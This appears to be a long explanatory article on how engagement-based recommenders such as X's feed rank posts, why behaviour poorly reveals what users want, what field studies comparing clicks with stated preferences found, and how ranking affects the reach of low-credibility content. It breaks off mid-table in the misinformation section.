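# Objective misspecification and deference to user judgement in recommender systems

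## How a recommender chooses what to show

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a person from a large pool. Familiar examples are the Facebook news feed, the YouTube homepage, Netflix's rows of films and the For You feed on X (formerly Twitter). Search engines and online shops do something similar. The pool is too large for anyone to go through unaided. Twitter said in 2023 that it had roughly 500 million posts a day, and any one person saw only a tiny fraction of them.

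Most large platforms choose what to show by predicting engagement, which means recorded behaviour towards an item, such as clicks, watch time, likes, replies and shares. They place items with higher predicted engagement nearer the top. The designers thereby use a forecast of what a person will do in place of a judgement of what the person wants, and the two can differ. People click on headlines that disappoint them and share stories that turn out to be false. Most proposed remedies bring the user's own judgement back in by asking people what they value, training on their answers, following their instructions or relying on their verdicts about what is true. But people can be deceived, and months of recommendations may have shaped the judgement that designers then rely on.

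X is the best-documented case. In March 2023 it became the first major social platform to publish its engagement formula, according to Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute. He also found that most major platforms use the same kind of design, so X's system is a fair guide to how the others work.

### From a pool of millions to one feed

Each time a person opened the feed in 2023, the software began by pulling about 1,500 candidate posts from hundreds of millions, roughly half from accounts the person followed and half from strangers. For followed accounts, a simple statistical model picked out recent posts, relying mainly on an estimate of how likely the reader and the author were to interact. For strangers, the software used the behaviour of people with similar tastes. One method sorted users and posts into some 145,000 communities,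 and the more a community's members liked a post, the more strongly the software tied the post to that community. Engagement therefore matters before any scoring takes place, because a stranger's post is unlikely to be among the 1,500 if nobody like the reader has engaged with it.

Next, a neural network with about 48 million parameters took in thousands of facts about the reader, the author, the post and their shared history. For each candidate post, it estimated the probabilities of ten reactions by the reader, including liking, retweeting and replying. Some of the ten were negative, such as tapping "not interested".

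Ten numbers do not give an order, so the software has to combine them. X multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

S = Σ (wₖ × pₖ)

Here pₖ is the predicted probability of action k, wₖ is the weight on that action, and S is the ranking score by which a recommender orders candidate items. On Twitter in 2023, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a retweet 1.0 and a like 0.5. Of the other positive weights, which Social Media Today listed, the largest was 75, for a reply that the post's author then engages with. Clicking into a conversation and staying at least two minutes had a weight of 10, and watching half of a video had a weight of 0.005.

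The platform has to choose these numbers because the data don't determine them. In their simulation study of X's ranking system, *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Li and Gao (2026) describe the probabilities as forecasts and the weights as the platform's judgement of how much each reaction is worth. Platforms revise that judgement often. Narayanan explains that Twitter stored the weights separately from the code for this reason, and had already changed the published file once by the time he wrote.

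This example uses only the three best-known weights to show the effect of adding up the weighted predictions. Suppose the network predicts that a reader will reply to Post A with probability 0.02, retweet it with probability 0.05 and like it with probability 0.30. For Post B, the probabilities are 0.03, 0.02 and 0.08.

Post A: 13.5 × 0.02 + 1.0 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.270 + 0.050 + 0.150 = **0.470**

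Post B: 13.5 × 0.03 + 1.0 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.405 + 0.020 + 0.040 = **0.465**

Post A ranks first, although the reader is 1.5 times as likely to reply to Post B. A's lead comes entirely from reactions that take one click. The score is a sum, so any action can substitute for any other at a fixed rate. With these weights, 27 percentage points of like probability add as much to the score as one percentage point of reply probability. Raising the weight on replies changes the rate, but other actions can still substitute for replies. Li and Gao argue that this substitution itself gives extra reach to posts from unreliable sources.

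The software filters posts both before and after scoring them. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, an article for a Russian security-news site, describes the filters as they stood in August 2026. Before ranking, the software drops duplicates, posts older than 48 hours, posts the reader has already seen, posts from accounts the reader has blocked or muted, and posts containing muted words. A separate system uses safety labels. If a post is labelled as spam or as having a malicious link, the software stops recommending it to people who don't follow the account, but followers may still see it.

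The platform also adjusts the score. A post from an account the reader does not follow keeps 75% of its score. Each additional post by the same author keeps less of its score, down to a quarter, so that no single account fills the feed. A last pass moves similar posts apart, which lowers the total score somewhat, and the platform then adds advertisements.

Twitter trained its ranker continuously on people's interactions with posts. People can interact only with posts they come across, so the ranker learns partly from the results of its own earlier selections. This feedback loop limits what anyone can learn from the published code. Narayanan gives the example of Twitter Blue, the paid tier, which multiplied the scores of subscribers' posts by two to four. The boost could less than double their reach or more than quadruple it, because a higher position changes who responds, and those responses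 change later predictions. Only the company could measure the actual effect, by running an experiment.

### What X published in 2026

X released its code again on 20 January 2026, ten days after its owner Elon Musk had promised to publish it and to repeat the release every four weeks, PPC Land (2026) reported. For the prediction stage, X had replaced the old ranker with a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, adapted from its Grok-1 language model. The newsletter helloai quotes the developers as having removed "every single hand-engineered feature"; the model estimates what is relevant to a person from that person's history of engagement. The combining stage had hardly changed and still computed the final score as a weighted sum, but X did not publish the weights it was using.

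Those came out on 13 August 2026, with the code that trains and serves the model. Pensler, in *Auf GitHub*, noted that the release also covered the system for filtering problematic content. Likes and reposts had the same weights as in 2023, while the weight on replies had fallen from 13.5 to 5. Antipov lists these among others:

| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Copying the link to share it | 20 |
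| Reply, quote, or sending by private message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

X's developers clarified the next day that the weights multiply predicted probabilities for one particular viewer, not counts of actual reports or likes. Many readers had taken the last line to mean that one report cancels 468 likes. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so its weight has to be large to affect the score noticeably. For a post with a like probability of 0.10 and a report probability of 0.0001, the like term adds 0.05 and the report term subtracts about 0.023.

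Under the August weights, Post A scores 0.30 and Post B scores 0.21. Post A's narrow lead has become wide because the action on which Post B was stronger now has less than half its previous weight.

Some of the behaviour that X predicts involves no click. Antipov notes that the August model already estimated the chance that a person would look at a post for a long time. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026), Musk said in October that X was developing models to predict viewing time better and to identify posts that people read to the end. X has not explained when these models will take effect or how much weight their predictions will have relative to likes and replies. In 2023, Narayanan approved of the fact that Twitter's formula seemed to leave out pausing over a post while scrolling. He worried that ranking by such involuntary signals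 spreads material that people cannot help staring at but would never choose to share.

### Naming the faults

*Objective misspecification* is a gap between the quantity a system maximises and the outcome its users or designers want. Clickbait is the standard example. Early recommenders ranked items by the chance of a click, so they promoted articles with gripping titles and little substance.

The clickbait case involves two kinds of evidence about what people want. A *revealed preference* is one that an observer infers from what a person does. For example, a streaming service might infer that a subscriber likes crime shows because she spent a week watching them. A *stated preference* is one the person reports when asked, as when the same subscriber says in a survey that she would rather watch documentaries.

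A recommender needs a *user model* to turn evidence into recommendations. A user model is a set of assumptions about how a person's behaviour relates to what they value. For instance, a service that takes every finished episode as a sign that the viewer was satisfied assumes that nobody leaves autoplay running out of habit.

*Deference* means letting the user's answer, instruction or veto override the system's own estimate of what the user wants. For example, X's muted-word filter removes any post containing a muted word before it reaches the ranker, however high it would have scored. A platform can also collect a lot of feedback without deferring to most of it. The "not interested" term in X's score is only one prediction in the sum, so a post that is likely enough to draw replies and shares can outweigh it.

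When a feed serves its users badly, at least three different things may be wrong, and public argument tends to run them together.

A recommender can fail because its objective is wrong. Suppose X wanted conversation above all, and its predictions for Posts A and B were perfect. Its formula would still rank Post A first. Better predictions would not fix this, because the formula adds up the wrong things.

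When the user model is wrong, the designers aim for what people value but misread the signs of it. They may assume people watch for a long time because they enjoy it, when the real reason is habit or morbid curiosity. Better evidence would help here, and an obvious way to get it is to ask people.

A company may also design its recommender to serve interests that differ from the user's. Twitter boosted posts by Twitter Blue subscribers because those subscribers paid, regardless of readers' stated or revealed preferences. Surveying readers would not have removed the boost, because Twitter had introduced it deliberately.

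A wrong user model, a misspecified objective and a conflict of interest between the company and its users can look identical from outside, because a single weight may reflect all three. A weight of 0.5 on likes could reflect the designers' belief about how well likes track value, a target for total likes, or an effort to keep people where they will see advertisements. The faults differ in how the designers would respond to good evidence that likes are a poor sign of what people value. If they would lower the weight, their user model was wrong. If they would keep it because their target is the number of likes, the objective is at fault. If they would keep it because likes bring in money, the company's interests conflict with those of its users. Remedies that consult the user work best in the first case, while in the last the company can consult users and still rank items as before.

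### How recommenders became an alignment problem

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems act on the goals of the people they serve. Much of it concerns future systems, but in 2019 Vendrov and Nixon argued in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* that people in the field should work on existing feeds. They defined an aligned recommender as one that serves what users would want with more information and more time to deliberate, takes little effort to supervise, and carries less risk of seriously harming users. Their main argument was that aligning recommenders and aligning future systems share technical problems, such as learning values from human feedback, and that researchers can quickly see which ideas work on a system with billions of users. They also warned that success could be dangerous, because feeds that seem benevolent could make people trust more powerful systems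 whose alignment rests on methods that stop working at higher levels of ability.

They overstated some of their case. The essay opened by blaming recommenders for addiction, damaged relationships and political radicalisation, but in 2021 they added a note conceding that the evidence for such harms was "quite weak and speculative". They held that their main argument did not depend on this evidence. That is true of the argument about shared technical problems, but less true of their estimate of the harm from bad recommendations, which assumed a 1% loss in well-being for the hours people spent on them.

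They also asked why companies had not already built better feeds if these are worth so much to users. They answered that the research is hard and that its benefits spread to everyone, so no single firm has reason to pay for it. They expected a lot of investment to follow once somebody showed that aligned recommenders were practical and profitable. In this explanation, most of the blame falls on wrong objectives and wrong user models, and rather little on the companies that profit from these errors.

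A year later Stray, Adler and Hadfield-Menell, in *What are you optimizing for?*, named the "recommender alignment problem" and widened it to cover the goals of users, designers and society. They found a common routine in how platforms had repaired their systems. Staff notice a problem such as clickbait, collect labelled examples, train a classifier on them, and use it to push such items down. The routine had worked, but slowly, for one problem at a time, and mostly for problems that the designers themselves happened to notice. A repair could also create a new problem, as when switching the objective from clicks to time spent in the app, which may reduce clickbait but increase addiction. They wanted recommenders to learn values through continuing interaction with users, and suggested, for example, showing people a summary of their past month and asking how well it matched their goals.

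An engineer on Netflix's recommender objected, in a comment on Vendrov and Nixon's essay, that he did not know what "aligned" meant in practice. He argued that people would surely prefer Netflix's suggestions to random ones, so the system was already aligned in a basic sense. Beyond that, he said, nobody had explained how to measure alignment, so he could not tell whether a change was progress. Another reader proposed a minimal standard, that a person should be better off because the recommender exists. He doubted that YouTube met it, having tried to turn off its recommendations because they took up more time than he wanted to give. This standard gives an engineer little help in choosing between two working versions of a feed. Stray and colleagues accepted that no single definition of value would do, and suggested starting with the well-being surveys that governments use.

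The engineer raised a harder problem with asking users what they want. Netflix earns its money from subscriptions rather than hours watched, so its interests should match its customers' if people pay for what they want. But suppose Netflix ranked films by what customers say they want, and more customers cancelled. The engineer did not think anyone could tell whether they had been wrong about what they wanted or had really wanted to leave Netflix.

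## Why behaviour is a poor guide to what users want

Inferring what people value from what they do requires an assumption about how well they pursue their values, and behaviour alone cannot show whether that assumption is right. So more viewing records would not have settled the Netflix engineer's doubt about the customers who cancelled.

### The identification problem

Suppose a man watches crime videos until one in the morning every night. He may love them and think they are worth the lost sleep. He may want to sleep but be unable to stop. Or he may care about neither and just leave autoplay running. All three explanations fit his viewing record and predict the same behaviour tomorrow, but a recommender should respond differently to each.

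Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, gave this difficulty a mathematical form. They split a person into two parts. A *reward function* R assigns a number to every action in every situation, according to how much the person values it. A *planner* p turns the reward function into conduct, and contains all of the person's competence, biases and weaknesses. The result is a *policy* π, a complete list of what the person does in each situation:

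p(R) = π

The observer sees a person's policy π and wants to infer their reward function R. Armstrong and Mindermann make this easier by assuming that the observer knows π perfectly, so watching for longer would teach nothing new. Even then, for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function and produce the policy regardless. So unless we limit how irrational people can be, every set of values is compatible with every record of behaviour.

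Scientists usually choose between competing explanations by preferring the simplest, but that doesn't work here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and by this measure some absurd explanations are very simple. One is that the man values nothing and acts by a fixed rule. Others are that he values doing exactly what he does and is perfectly rational, or that he hates everything he does and is perfectly incompetent at avoiding it. A program for any of these needs little beyond the policy itself. A believable explanation also has to separate his tastes from his weaknesses, which makes it longer. Reversing both produces another explanation of about the same length, in which he wants the opposite of what he seems to want and reliably fails to get it. This part of the argument is not a full proof, because program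 length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the right explanation was the shortest.

A wrong guess about what a person wants could lose much of the value at stake. Whatever a system does on the person's behalf, there is some reward function that fits everything the person has done and under which the system loses at least half as much value as the worst possible system could.

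To get past this problem, an observer needs a *normative assumption*, a claim about what counts as valuing something or as making a mistake, which observation cannot supply. People make such assumptions all the time, and mostly the same ones, so they often agree about who is being irrational. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives the example of someone who is red in the face and shouting insults. Everyone assumes that this person is angry and that the anger is unpleasant. The paper compares normative assumptions to the labels in a training set, because a machine cannot learn values from raw behaviour unless somebody labels part of it. Programmers may do this without noticing, for instance when they correct what they see as an obvious error in the data.

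Behaviour is still useful evidence. If a designer assumes that people mostly finish the films they like, they can learn a lot from viewing records about which films those are. But the conclusions can be no better than the assumption. In inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers goals from actions, researchers usually assume that people tend to choose what is best for them and otherwise err at random. Random errors average out as data accumulate, but the man who watches past his bedtime makes the same error every night, so more data would only strengthen the system's inference that he prefers videos to sleep.

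Better psychological models can reduce such errors but will not remove them. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) both assume that no model of human behaviour will ever be exact. The practical question is then how wrong the inferred values can be when the model is only slightly wrong.

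### How a well-meaning platform goes wrong

Inferring what users want from their behaviour can turn an attempted improvement to a feed into a harm. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) imagine a platform whose only goal is its users' welfare, so it has no conflict of interest. It still fails because it treats long sessions as a sign of satisfaction. They compare it to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing a guest empty it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have been hoping somebody would take the bowl away.

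In their model, the user has a reflective self, which looks ahead and weighs costs against benefits, and an impulsive self, which reacts only to the item on the screen. Four numbers describe how the two respond to a feed:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could have done in the time one item takes.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self is still interested.
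- p is the chance that an item grips the impulsive self, so that the user goes on to the next item without deciding to. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's *moreishness*.

While interest lasts, the user wants to continue anyway, so the impulsive self makes no difference. The user sees the first item for certain, the second with probability q, the third with probability q², and so on. The expected number of these items is therefore 1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q), and each brings a net gain of v − W.

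When interest runs out, the reflective self would like to leave, but it can do so only after an item that fails to grip. The user therefore sees one unwanted item with probability p, a second with probability p², and so on, which adds up to p/(1 − p). These items bring no value and still cost W each. Adding the two stretches together gives the same formulas as in the paper:

Expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

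Expected net utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − Wp/(1 − p)

The reflective self knows these averages and decides whether to open the app. If the net utility is negative, the user stays away and session length drops to zero.

Take v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.8, and let the platform change only how moreish its content is:

| Moreishness p | Expected session length (items) | Expected net utility |
|---|---|---|
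| 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 7.3 | 0.17 |
| 0.75 | 0, because the user quits | 0 (a visit would have brought −0.5) |

The platform can see the second column but not the third, so each increase in p up to 0.7 looks like an improvement. Past p = 5/7, or about 0.714, the user stops using the platform. At that threshold, sessions average 7.5 items and the user gains nothing from them. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when moreishness is the only thing a platform can vary, the setting with the longest sessions always leaves the user with a utility of exactly zero.

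Studying session lengths more closely would not help the platform. A session consists of a wanted stretch followed by an unwanted one, and the platform cannot tell from its length where the first ended. Swapping the values of p and q leaves the whole distribution of session lengths unchanged, so the identification problem arises even in a model with only two possible causes of behaviour. Suppose items are worth 3 and W is still 1. A feed with q = 0.8 and p = 0.7 gives the user a net utility of 7.7, while a feed with q = 0.7 and p = 0.8 gives 2.7, but no statistic of session length can distinguish them.

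The decision to open the app is more informative, because in this model the reflective self makes it. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms look at how many people come as well as how long they stay. If users differ in how much they value the content, those who value it least will leave first, which gives the platform some warning. By the same reasoning, the Netflix customers who cancelled were acting on their considered view, and the engineer should have given their cancellations more weight than an evening's viewing.

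Engagement and welfare rise together under some conditions. If nothing on the platform is moreish, and the platform finds content that is more valuable and holds interest for longer, sessions lengthen because users are getting more out of them. The two can also rise together up to a point when more moreish content is also more enjoyable. Suppose v = 1.5 + p, with W and q as in the table. The user's utility climbs from 2.5 to about 4.0 as p goes from 0 to 0.55, then falls to zero at p = 0.87. Session length grows throughout, from 5 items at p = 0 to 6.2 at p = 0.55 and 11.9 at p = 0.87. A platform that stopped at 6.2 items would have served its users well, but it could not have identified that stopping point from its session data.

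Low moreishness alone is not quite enough to make engagement a safe objective, because content can also hold people for longer while giving them less per item, as when a long series of instructional videos replaces one short video that would have done the job. Kleinberg and colleagues show that whenever the most engaging content differs from the best content for users, it must be either more moreish or more drawn out in this way. If a platform can exclude both, maximising engagement is nearly harmless. For example, if no content has a p above 0.05 and every item is worth almost exactly 1.5, users lose at most about 0.08 in utility.

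The model makes its own normative assumption that the reflective self's preferences are the user's real ones. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that they chose this perspective. Someone who thinks an evening of crisps was a good evening could reject it, and nothing in the guest's behaviour would prove that person wrong.

### A recommender that knows its user perfectly

Kleinberg's platform optimises for the right objective but uses the wrong model of its users. Gorman and Armstrong simulated the opposite case, a video recommender that can have complete information about its user but optimises for getting videos watched to the end.

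Each day the recommender picks one video out of 1,000. Every video has five features that matter to people's preferences, such as genre and storyline, and five that work on their irrationalities, such as cliffhangers. Every simulated user has five matching tastes and five matching weaknesses. Let d be the distance between a video and the user's tastes, and s the distance between its tricks and the user's weaknesses. The probability that the user finishes the video is

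e^(−d² − s²)

so a close match on either side makes finishing more likely. Only the match with tastes does the user any good. A finished video is worth 10 − 100d² to the user, and whatever the user would otherwise have done is worth 0. Watching is therefore a gain only if d² is below 0.1.

Gorman and Armstrong averaged the results over 150 users. One recommender knew each user's tastes and weaknesses and always chose the video most likely to keep the user watching. Users finished about 77% of its videos, but their average reward was about −2.4, so they would have been better off doing something else. An aligned recommender with the same knowledge always chose the video that best fitted the user's tastes. Users finished only about 46% of its videos, but their average reward was about +3. A company that compared the two systems by completed views would pick the harmful one.

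The amount of harm also depended on what information the recommender started with. A system given only the user's tastes and one given only the user's weaknesses were equally good at getting videos finished, because the formula treats the two alike. The system that started with tastes did the least harm at first and became more harmful as it learned the weaknesses. The one that started with weaknesses initially exploited them as much as it could, then became less harmful as it learned the user's tastes. Both moved towards the −2.4 of the fully informed system.

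These figures depend on choices that Gorman and Armstrong made. The loss is about 3 points per finished video, so if every video were worth slightly more than 3 additional points, the watch-maximiser would benefit its users, although the aligned system would still be well ahead. But on any scale, better knowledge of the user cannot repair the wrong objective. A system that infers values from behaviour also needs a good account of people's irrationalities, which is what it would need to exploit them. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that systems should learn values directly instead of learning biases first and then deducing values.

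### When people are asked about what they see

Models can show that engagement and welfare may diverge. Whether they do on real platforms, and by how much, has to be measured, and so far researchers have done this by comparing what people do with what they say.

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) used ratings from 898 people to build two recommenders for news articles. One predicted how much a person would "actually" want to read an article, and the other how much they would "ideally" want to. They then ran a preregistered experiment with 6,488 new participants. Each participant was offered one recommended article and could accept it or take a random one. Whatever they chose, everyone read the recommended article, so that the reactions did not come only from people who had accepted it.

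In the main comparison, which covered 2,504 cases where the two recommenders disagreed, 52% of readers accepted an article that matched their actual preferences and 40% accepted one that matched their ideal preferences. Readers of the "actual" articles also enjoyed them more, by 4.02 to 3.52 on a seven-point scale. But they felt less well off for having read them (3.20 against 3.91) and thought their time less well spent (3.87 against 4.26). The "ideal" recommender was more likely to suggest personal finance tips, and the "actual" one a celebrity paternity scandal. In this comparison, clicks correctly predicted enjoyment, which most people value, but not whether readers judged the article worth reading.

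Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied this question on Twitter in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users in the United States, who installed a browser extension. The extension collected the first ten posts in each user's ranked feed, while the researchers fetched the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. The chronological feed is a useful baseline because it already reflects the user's choice of whom to follow. If the ranked feed contains angrier posts than the chronological one, that choice cannot fully explain the difference.

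Participants then answered questions about each post, with the two sets mixed in random order. They judged what the post's author was feeling, reported their own feelings, and said whether they wanted to see similar posts on Twitter. The table gives the difference between the ranked and chronological feeds in standard deviations (SD), which measure how much posts in the chronological feed varied.

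| Outcome | Ranked feed relative to chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 SD |
| Author expresses hostility to a political out-group | +0.24 SD |
| Post has a strong partisan leaning | +0.24 SD |
| Reader feels angry | +0.27 SD |
| Reader feels happy | +0.12 SD |
| Reader's view of the opposing political side | −0.17 SD |
| Reader wants posts like this (all posts) | +0.06 SD |
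| Reader wants posts like this (political posts) | −0.18 SD |

The last two rows matter most. Across all posts, people slightly preferred the ranked selection, so the study does not support the general claim that engagement ranking gives people what they don't want. But the gain is very small for a system that uses thousands of facts about each reader and post. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed than with the chronological one. For political posts, users preferred the chronological selection.

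Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed that ranks by stated preference. They scored the roughly twenty posts each person had judged (1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no") and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, and its readers were happier. However, it was less partisan almost entirely because it dropped posts from the reader's political opponents. Attacks on the reader's own side were rarer than in Twitter's feed, but attacks on the other side were about as common.

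This tilt may be avoidable. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile posts instead of at random, hostility fell sharply and the reader's own side gained no extra share. They had only about twenty posts per person to choose from, half of them selected by Twitter's ranking, so civil posts by opponents may have been scarce. A platform with millions of posts could find more. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole.

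The next large study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), compared feeds with people's general values instead of their verdicts on single posts. The researchers recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas to match the population on ethnicity, gender and party. Participants filled in a standard questionnaire on 19 basic values, including tradition, caring and hedonism. A browser extension collected posts from their Following and For You feeds, and a language model labelled the values each post expressed. The researchers could then estimate which values made a post from a followed account more likely to reach the For You feed.

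They compared the results with each participant's own ordering of the 19 values, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree completely and −1 when they are reversed. The values in posts from followed accounts correlated with participants' own at 0.302, so people had chosen accounts that broadly suited them. For the values that X's ranking promoted, the correlation was −0.150. The ranking gave more reach to posts about following rules, security and tradition, and less to posts about caring and dependability.

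The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.229) than for Republicans (−0.041). In a replication, the figure was −0.199 for Democrats and slightly positive for Republicans (0.037). It is therefore safer to say that X's ranking ran against Democrats' stated values than against everyone's. The estimates of what X promoted also cover the whole sample, so the mismatch may come as much from a tilt common to all feeds as from anything X learned about individual users.

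Epstein and colleagues suspect replies. They recorded what participants did in the 24 hours after the feeds were collected:

| Participant's action | Correlation with own values, Democrats | Correlation with own values, Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Repost | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Like | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Reply | −0.070 | 0.056 |

People mostly liked and reposted posts that agreed with their values, but replied to posts whether or not they agreed with those values. In 2023, X's ranking formula gave a predicted reply 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The researchers propose that Democrats replied to posts they objected to, X learned from those replies to show them more such posts, and these drew further replies.

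The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The engagement data consist of 961 actions by 149 people, and only about 65 of those actions (6.8%) were replies. Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs a causal test. Stanford's own news article, *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026), overstates the finding by reporting that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. In the study's data, users were less likely to like or repost such content, and likes and reposts were far more common than replies.

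Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, partly supported the explanation but disputed that it still applies. In a post quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), he confirmed that the ranking had once favoured replies and said that the reply predictor had been the largest source of ragebait, meaning posts that provoke angry responses. He said that in July 2026 the company had boosted that predictor fifteenfold for posts by friends, and that ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude. If so, X came close to running the missing experiment. The 2024 figures may therefore be a poor guide to what X's users see now, but they remain good evidence of what can happen when a platform treats every reaction as a request for more.

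### Do survey answers mislead as well?

Each of these studies measures behaviour against what people say, and a defender of engagement ranking can reply that people's answers are no more reliable than their clicks. Economists have traditionally given more weight to choices, because answers may not predict behaviour and respondents may say what they think the researcher wants to hear. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) adds that a question's wording can sway the answer. According to *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023), even the meaning of a simple rating shifts with the rater's mood, the available reference points and the time since the person watched or read the item.

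Ratings also come only from people who choose to give them. In a survey of music listeners reported in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (2012), 64.85% said that their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it, and most rated songs they loved more often than songs they felt indifferent about. *USM* (2024) points out that the recommender further distorts ratings because people can rate only what it shows them.

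Netflix used to ask viewers to rate films from one to five stars, and later changed to thumbs up or down. *Simple Surveys* (2019) gives two reasons for the change. Thumbs take less thought, so more people respond. They also blur the distinction that viewers drew between "great films" and "guilty pleasures", which brought ratings closer to what people went on watching. That distinction is noise when predicting viewing, but by blurring it Netflix lost some of its most useful information about what people value.

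Most of these objections apply less to the field studies than to everyday ratings. Milli and colleagues asked about every post in both top tens, so participants could not pick which posts to judge. The random order spread tiredness and bad moods evenly over the two feeds. But the study cannot rule out that people enjoy political fights and are reluctant to admit it. If so, they would say they don't want angry political posts, and because the ranked feed had more of those, this alone could produce a lower rating for its political posts.

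A similar doubt applies to the questionnaire that Epstein and colleagues used, since people may overstate how much they care about others. However, the accounts participants followed, the posts they liked and above all the posts they reposted agreed with the values they had declared. Only their replies did not. A platform that gives replies a large weight therefore relies on the one kind of behaviour that conflicts with both users' stated values and the rest of their behaviour.

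Surveys do not escape the identification problem. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, answering a survey is also behaviour, and inferring a value from the answer still requires an assumption about how the person produces answers. But surveys provide evidence with different faults. The pull of the next video does not affect an answer that someone gives after closing the app, and the wish to look respectable probably has little effect on what someone watches alone at night. The conclusion is fairly safe when the two kinds of evidence agree; otherwise, somebody has to decide which to believe and give a reason.

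Kleinberg and colleagues propose that a platform with too few survey answers to train a recommender on can still use them to check whether engagement is a good guide to what its users want. If changes that raise engagement tend to lower reported satisfaction, the platform should rely on engagement less.

However, it has to compare versions of the feed rather than long sessions with short ones. In the first worked example, raising p from 0 to 0.5 lengthened the average session but cut the user's utility from 2.5 to 1.5. With p at 0.5, though, a session of five items is worth 0.79 to the user on average and a session of ten is worth 2.64, because very long sessions mostly come from lasting interest. An analyst who looked only at these values would wrongly conclude that longer is better.

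Questions about single posts also miss what people want from a feed as a whole. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) readily separated content that draws engagement from content that an ideal feed would put first. When they described that ideal, they considered the whole feed, including its balance of perspectives. Someone may say no to each post from the other side and still want a feed that contains some of them. The tilt in Milli's simulated feed could partly come from asking about posts one at a time.

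Asking about general values has the same weakness. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that feeds ranked by people's declared values differ substantially from engagement-driven ones. Such a feed could still show people only what they already agree with, a prospect Epstein told 404 Media he found frightening. He guessed that many people want to encounter diverse views, but said that the 19 values on his questionnaire may not include this wish.

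## How engagement ranking affects the reach of false content

When someone writes a false post, a few people see it and some of them react. The recommender predicts from those reactions that other people would react too, and shows the post more widely. Ranking by engagement could increase the reach of false posts because people react more to them, because the formula overvalues the kind of reaction they get, or because posters learn that false posts attract a larger audience. The evidence is much better for some of these mechanisms than for others.

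### Do false stories spread faster?

In *The spread of true and false news online* (2018), Vosoughi, Roy and Aral followed about 126,000 Twitter cascades from 2006 to 2017, all carrying stories that fact-checkers had investigated. A cascade is a post and all the retweets that descend from it. False stories spread "farther, faster, deeper and more broadly" than true ones, reaching more people in less time and through longer chains of retweets (as summarised by Fernández, Bellogín and Cantador in *Analysing the Effect of Recommendation Algorithms on the Amplification of Misinformation*, 2021).

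Juul and Ugander reanalysed the same data in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021). Large cascades tend to be deep and broad because they are large, so comparing all false cascades with all true ones does not separate differences in shape from differences in size. When Juul and Ugander compared false and true cascades of equal size, the differences in shape almost entirely disappeared.

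False cascades were still larger on average, so this doesn't refute the original finding. But it removes the reason to think that false stories spread by a different mechanism. The simplest remaining explanation is that people are slightly more likely to share a false story, and a small difference can compound. If each share of a true story leads to an average of 0.8 further shares, the average cascade has 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 shares. If each share of a false story leads to 0.9, the average is 10.

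Engagement ranking cannot have caused most of what Vosoughi and colleagues observed. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that Twitter introduced its ranked feed only in 2016, so for most of the study period people were sharing false stories without it. The result also covers only stories that fact-checkers investigated, and the true ones may not resemble ordinary news. Still, a recommender that ranks by predicted engagement could turn a small difference in retweeting into a larger difference in exposure. Whether it does depends on its formula, which also counts reactions other than retweets.

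### One-click reactions in place of replies

Li and Gao tried to isolate the formula's contribution on X, using 40.3 million posts about the United States election from May to November 2024. That was too many posts to fact-check, so they judged the sources instead. *Low-credibility content* means items from sources that fact-checkers or rating bodies consider unreliable, and most studies in this field use it as a stand-in for false content. Li and Gao matched the links in each post against a list of misinformation sites and a list of mainstream news outlets, which let them label about 2.2% of the posts, 0.82% as low-credibility and 1.38% as high-credibility.

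They then divided reactions by effort. A like or a retweet takes one click, often without reading. A reply or a quote (a repost with a comment added) takes some writing. Among posts that had drawn the same total engagement, the two kinds of source received different mixtures:

| Average per post | High-credibility | Low-credibility |
|---|---|---|
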